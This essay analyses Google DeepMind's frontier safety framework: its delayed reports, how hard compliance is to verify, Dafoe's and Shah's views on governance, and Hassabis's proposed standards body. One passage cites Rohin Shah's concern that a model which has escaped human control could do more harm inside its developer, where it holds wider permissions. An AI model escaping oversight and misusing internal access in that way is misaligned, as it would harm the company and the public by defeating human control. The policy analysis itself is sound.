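- *The Seoul commitments.* These call for public transparency about how a company carries out its framework, but set no deadline for reporting on a particular model. The parliamentarians had a reasonable case that the delay went against their purpose. It is less clear that it went against their wording.
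- *The White House commitments.* These include a promise to publish reports on significant new public models. Here the charge is stronger, though it depends on whether an experimental release counts and on how soon a report should follow.

The case is awkward for Dafoe's account because the White House commitments were his best evidence that Google was serious. One might have expected a company with a work stream for every promise to have the report ready, though publishing it some weeks late is a different failing from never publishing it.

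The episode shows that Google's compliance with the framework is hard to verify from outside. Under version 2.0, Google had to approve a response plan internally once the model triggered the cybersecurity alert. While the model was in public use without a model card, outsiders could not know that this requirement applied, let alone whether Google had met it. They still cannot directly check who approved the plan or how well Google protected the model's weights.

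The target of implementing the framework by early 2025 raises a similar difficulty. Version 1.0 did not define implementation, so an outsider could say that Google met the target or missed it without contradicting the text. When Google announced version 2.0 that February, it said it had already used the framework in evaluating Gemini 2.0, which, taken at face value, means it met the target. But version 1.0 had also left the matching of safeguards to CCLs for later, and Google did not do this until version 2.0, where the safeguards were recommendations.

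Later reports came out closer to each model's release. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and the framework report on Gemini 3 Pro both appeared in the month of release, the first of them before the parliamentarians' letter. In October 2026, Dragan and Popa published their account of Gemini 4 Argon's safety on the day the model became generally available.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long and has separate sections on independent outside testing for CBRN risks, cybersecurity and manipulation. This partly answers the complaint about external accountability, but version 3.1 of the framework doesn't oblige Google to do the same for its next model.

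### What a breach would cost

The framework includes no penalty for breaking it. Google can also rewrite the text, and has done so three times, so it can change a rule that becomes inconvenient instead of breaking it. As an example from another field, the Future of Life Institute says that between 2024 and 2026 Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all gradually reversed earlier bans on military uses of their technology.

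Until lawmakers began requiring companies to follow their own published frameworks, companies mainly had their reputations at stake. The Future of Life Institute intends its index to create reputational pressure by making companies' safety practices easy to compare. But this pressure has limits. By late 2025, 20 companies had joined the Seoul commitments, but METR could find only 12 published policies, so at least eight signatories had apparently not produced the document they had promised.

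A company can also show that it is serious by giving something up. Google's 13-day restriction of Gemini 4 Argon is the best example so far. Every day of delay left paying customers free to choose a competitor, and a company engaged only in cheap talk would have had little reason to accept that risk.

Google gave up little, though. When the restriction began, Kavukcuoglu described the model as "rolling out soon", so Google may have planned the short delay from the start. Early access for cyber defenders was a selling point as well as a precaution. It is also unclear whether the framework required the restriction. A stronger test would come if a model reached a CCL when Google had no adequate safeguards ready and a rival was about to release something similar. The wording of version 3.1 would let Google either hold such a model back or cite the rival's weaker safeguards as a reason to release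 it.

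## Who should decide when a model is too dangerous

Under every version of the framework, Google judges the danger of models that it also wants to sell. Wiblin called this "an enormous conflict of interest". He told Dafoe he had not found serious people who thought total self-regulation was the way forward, and asked whether Google DeepMind was doing anything to let outsiders make such decisions.

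The company still makes these decisions itself. Google (2026) said in an update on its responsibility work that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum "approves model releases".

### From company rules to a common standard

Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that governance "ultimately needs to be multilayered", with roles for government regulation, third-party evaluations and non-profits. He said companies had moved first, but their frameworks were a "first best guess" at future governance and an invitation for others to join in. He argued that companies needed to converge on one standard that balanced safety against innovation and other interests, because having a separate framework for each company would benefit neither the companies nor society.

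He named several ways to reach that goal. Google was talking to the British and American AI safety institutes, government bodies that study advanced models. It had co-founded the Frontier Model Forum, where the companies that build such models work on shared safety standards, and Dafoe's team had helped set up a related fund for safety research. Google was also contributing to the European Union's code of practice, which sets out how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the EU's AI Act.

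None of this quite answered Wiblin's question. The institutes could test and advise, but they could not stop a release. The Forum's members had the same conflict of interest as Google. Only the EU code was backed by law. Dafoe described who should eventually have authority, but gave little evidence that Google had begun to transfer any of it.

### Risks that no test of a model will find

Even a perfect common standard for companies would leave out structural risks. Dafoe's example was the railway. According to a number of historians, railways gave an advantage to whichever country mobilized its army first, and their schedules made mobilization very hard to stop once it had begun. Both effects made war more likely, but inspecting a train, or what Dafoe called a "railroad-level eval", would not have revealed them.

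He made a similar point about the Cuban Missile Crisis. The danger came from a rivalry that pushed both governments into brinkmanship, even though the weapons had no design fault and legitimate leaders controlled them.

Suppose two hostile states each have a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. Google's tests under the framework might measure that skill accurately, but they would not show whether each government now feels it must attack before the other repairs its systems. Dafoe and Wiblin agreed that such risks are a matter for governments, and Dafoe added that those that cross borders need an international solution.

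### Falling costs and the "win condition"

A company's rules also cover only its own models. Wiblin worried that strict controls at Google would achieve little if someone else could build an equally powerful model cheaply. Dafoe cited an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group, that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. That would cut the cost of training to about a ninth in two years, which he rounded to a tenth. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $10 million in two years and $1 million in four. Cheaper hardware would lower the cost even faster.

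Dafoe found this less alarming than some analysts do, because a two-year-old model is much worse than the best ones. Responsible developers might control the best models and use them to defend against people misusing older ones. "I think that's the win condition," he said. Wiblin was uneasy about a world that always needs someone with the newest model to defend against misuse of older ones, but he could not think of an alternative.

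The plan works only if the lead lasts. Dafoe's arithmetic concerns the cost of training an equivalent model from scratch. But if a rival publishes the weights of a comparable model after six months, anyone can download it, and the lead is six months whatever training costs. Dafoe accepted that open weights were probably the most significant way for frontier capabilities to spread. A model's age can also be a poor guide to its danger, because a model that can give real help with a biological weapon can still do so after a better one comes out.

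The balance between attack and defence also matters. Dafoe described an argument by Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, that open weights are safe because good actors have far more resources than bad ones, perhaps $100 for every $1. This works if preventing or repairing the damage from $1 of attack spending costs defenders about $1. If it costs $1,000, they can pay for only a tenth of the defence they need.

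Dafoe thought biological weapons were often skewed in this way, because a disease can do great damage before a vaccine reaches most people. He also criticized AI researchers for relying too much on analogies with computer security. A developer can fix a software flaw and send the repair to everyone, but human bodies and social habits are much harder to fix.

His win condition is therefore much more convincing for cyberattacks than for biology. Google has tried a small version of it by giving vetted defenders early access to Gemini 4 models. For biology, keeping the dangerous ability out of circulation matters more, and that requires restraint from every developer that could build it.

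### What Dafoe's theory implies about restraint

Dafoe has argued in his academic work that competition forces groups to adopt new technology, which suggests that such restraint is fragile. His main example was Japan, which gave up firearms under the Tokugawa shoguns and went without them for roughly 200 years. In 1853 the American naval officer Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade, and within a few decades Japan had modernized. Dafoe said the Japanese had made a real choice, but it could last only as long as the West chose not to force a different one on them. Wiblin added that being an island had delayed that pressure.

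Dafoe did not apply this theory to the framework in the interview, but it fits closely. A company that holds back a model is in something like Japan's position, and Google's wealth gives it some protection, as the sea did for Japan. If the theory is right, Google's restraint should weaken as rivals catch up, even if its leaders are sincere. The theory would also predict the clauses that let Google take account of rivals' weaker safeguards.

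So the theory supports common rules by giving a reason to distrust any one company's restraint, including Google's. It also implies that a law binding every American company would remove the pressure among them but not the pressure between the United States and China. Dafoe thought that pressure could change. He noted that military competition had declined a great deal in the modern era and that the world now shares more of a common culture, although claims about national security still strongly influence politics.

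### Public consent and binding law

Wiblin raised two more objections. The first came from campaigners such as Pause AI, who argue that companies are exposing everyone to a possible catastrophe without asking them. He said the campaigners would at least want Congress or Parliament to decide explicitly that the benefits outweigh the risks. People in other countries have even less say.

Dafoe took the concern seriously, but he disagreed that companies were proceeding without any democratic involvement. He pointed to the press, social media, non-profits, regulators and the safety institutes. He also mentioned the older idea of citizen juries, in which a representative group is paid to learn about a technology and then advises on its use. He thought part of the answer was for companies to deliver benefits such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of proteins.

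These channels let people influence AI development, but the campaigners were asking for a vote on it, and giving people benefits later is not the same as getting their consent. Dafoe came closer to their position when he said neither companies nor "even a narrow governmental agency" could fully determine which safeguards powerful models need. He wanted experts in medicine, cyber defence and biological risk to work towards a consensus. Google nevertheless published its own recommended security levels a few months later.

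Wiblin also complained that companies do not back laws that would bind them. Dafoe cited Google's voluntary promises and its work on the EU code, which he called "a quite meaningful form of regulation".

Google's record since then is mixed. Wiblin may have been thinking of SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the most expensive models follow safety plans and exposed them to legal action over severe harm. Google sought substantial changes to the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, shortly before the interview. A year later, California passed a narrower law, SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed and Google had not.

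The best evidence for Dafoe's side is that Google signed the EU code in 2025, which Meta refused to do. Google signed despite warning that the code and the AI Act could slow AI development in Europe. But the AI Act applies to Google whether or not it signs, and the code offers a recognized way to comply. Wiblin's complaint is better supported on American state law.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents, with fines for violations. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. Google can therefore face legal consequences for breaching its own framework, which was not the case when Dafoe spoke. But Google still sets the thresholds and chooses the safeguards, and by penalizing broken commitments, the state laws also give companies a reason to promise less.

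The EU code shifts more of the judgement to people outside the company. Companies that sign it must give the EU's AI Office their framework and a report on each model the code covers, and in many cases must arrange independent evaluation. Harmful manipulation is one of the risks they must assess, and Google added its CCL for manipulation about two months after the code came out. The timing suggests the code influenced Google's framework, though Google may have had its own reasons.

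### Hassabis's standards body

In a July 2026 essay, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an institution that could apply a common standard. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) described the essay as a personal manifesto, so the proposal does not commit Google.

Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, took as his model the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American stockbrokers under federal oversight. Industry would provide most of the money for the new body, and its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. It would work as follows:

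1. The body sets benchmarks, and any model that reaches certain scores counts as a frontier model, whatever its country of origin and whether or not its weights are public.
2. At first, companies voluntarily submit these models for review up to 30 days before release.
3. Once the tests have proved reliable, a model must pass them before a company can deploy it in the United States.
4. If the danger becomes serious enough, the body can coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies.

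The body would at first design its tests with the companies, but would later write its own and keep them secret so that developers could not train their models to pass. This is much closer to what Wiblin had asked for than anything Dafoe described in 2024. From the third step on, Google could no longer release a model in its largest market on its judgement alone.

*Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*, by Peers, listed two rivals, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, among those who praised the idea. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that Hassabis, Altman and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all wanted outside scrutiny before release, under one American system instead of a patchwork of state laws. State laws were the main American rules already binding these companies' frameworks. If a voluntary federal scheme replaced them, companies could end up with fewer legal duties,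 at least until the scheme became mandatory.

Critics thought the proposal was inadequate to the danger Hassabis described. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction, objected that it had no plan for handling a model that proved dangerous. This is a little harsh, since a failed model could eventually be kept off the American market, but Hassabis did not explain how a slowdown would work. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy analyst, feared that industry would capture the proposed standards body and wanted a full government regulator to oversee it, as the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees FINRA. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* questioned why China would heed an American standards body.

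Eli Tyre, another critic, asked whether a company could avoid review by never releasing a model and using it only to build stronger ones. The proposal leaves this gap because it ties reviews to release. Google's framework is stricter here because it requires approval for some high-risk internal uses.

Dafoe does not appear to have commented publicly on the proposal. It fits the preference for a single standard he expressed in 2024, but at the time he did not call for such a body or for a power to coordinate slowdowns.

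### Expert oversight or trust

Rohin Shah has argued for a different approach. He leads work on the safety and alignment of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people at most tasks) at Google DeepMind, and he helped write version 2.0 of the framework. He told 80,000 Hours that his opinions were his own. Wiblin says they recorded the conversation on 4 December 2025, so it was not a reply to Hassabis.

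Shah thinks public commitments do not work. Research changes, so a promise that looks wise today may become harmful, and a company that wants to escape a promise will find a way. His example was Anthropic, which began with strong commitments and later softened them. Google's first framework avoided the word "commit", and critics called it weak, but Shah thought it described more accurately what Google would do. His argument gives Dafoe some support on sincerity, but it also implies that the framework's text does little to hold Google to anything.

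Shah wants outside experts to have enough access to examine a company's practices in detail and publish what they find, with sensitive parts removed. He agreed with Wiblin's comparison to central banks, whose specialists are in constant contact with the banks they supervise. In the meantime, he favours detailed public scorecards that companies would compete to score well on.

Shah also doubts the value of tests required just before a release, which are central to Hassabis's plan. Launch schedules are tight, so a deadline encourages companies to make tests quick instead of good. He would rather test regularly and leave a safety margin, as in version 1.0 of the framework. He also thinks a model that has escaped human control could do more harm inside the company, where it has more permissions. His argument is strongest if progress is as smooth as he expects. If a new model were much more capable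 than expected, a check before release could catch what an earlier test had missed.

When asked whether his team could veto a dangerous model, Shah said its role was advisory. He would take a concern to his manager, Anca Dragan, who could recommend against a launch, but if Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, disagreed, Pichai would decide. Shah did not think safety staff should see themselves as the company's adversaries. Still, his answer illustrates the conflict of interest, because the person responsible for Google's business makes the final decision.

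The machine learning researcher Andreas Kirsch argued in 2026 that DeepMind had relied on trust where it needed governance. When Hassabis sold the company to Google in 2014, he reportedly secured an independent ethics board, which met once, informally, and then lapsed. Google ruled out weapons and surveillance work in 2018, dropped those exclusions in 2025 and signed a contract with the Pentagon in 2026. Alex Turner, a researcher who resigned over that contract, wrote in Transformer that Hassabis had first wanted safety guarantees that were "trustless", meaning they would not depend on anyone's good faith. Hassabis later chose to build "real trust" and to be included in discussions when safety questions arose.

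Dafoe gave much the same reason for joining DeepMind, so Kirsch's criticism applies to him too, though less fully, because Dafoe also wants outside regulation. The evidence concerns military contracts, which the framework does not govern, so it cannot show that Google would ignore a CCL. It does show that having a say inside the company may not be enough when the company wants something badly. But the ethics board and the 2018 exclusions were attempts at governance that relied on more than trust, and they failed too. Kirsch's history is therefore a better argument for rules that Google cannot rewrite than for Google adopting more rules of its own.

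Some staff have looked for another check on these decisions. A DeepMind researcher told Fortune (2026) in May that a union might win employees a role in ethics reviews or deployment decisions. The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) later reported that Google was concentrating its AI leadership at its California headquarters, away from DeepMind's base in London. Hassabis gave up his post as chief executive three weeks after publishing his proposal. Three engineers told Fortune (2026) in August that the lab was losing some of its independence as a result.

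The transfer of responsibility staff to Google's global affairs group raised the same worry. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reported fears that the staff would lose access as well as independence. A team that checks new models for danger needs early access to them.

There is no sign that Dafoe's own team moved. The reports describe a responsibility team, and Dafoe had spoken of the responsibility teams as separate partners of his small group. The change could still affect his work because he relied on those teams.
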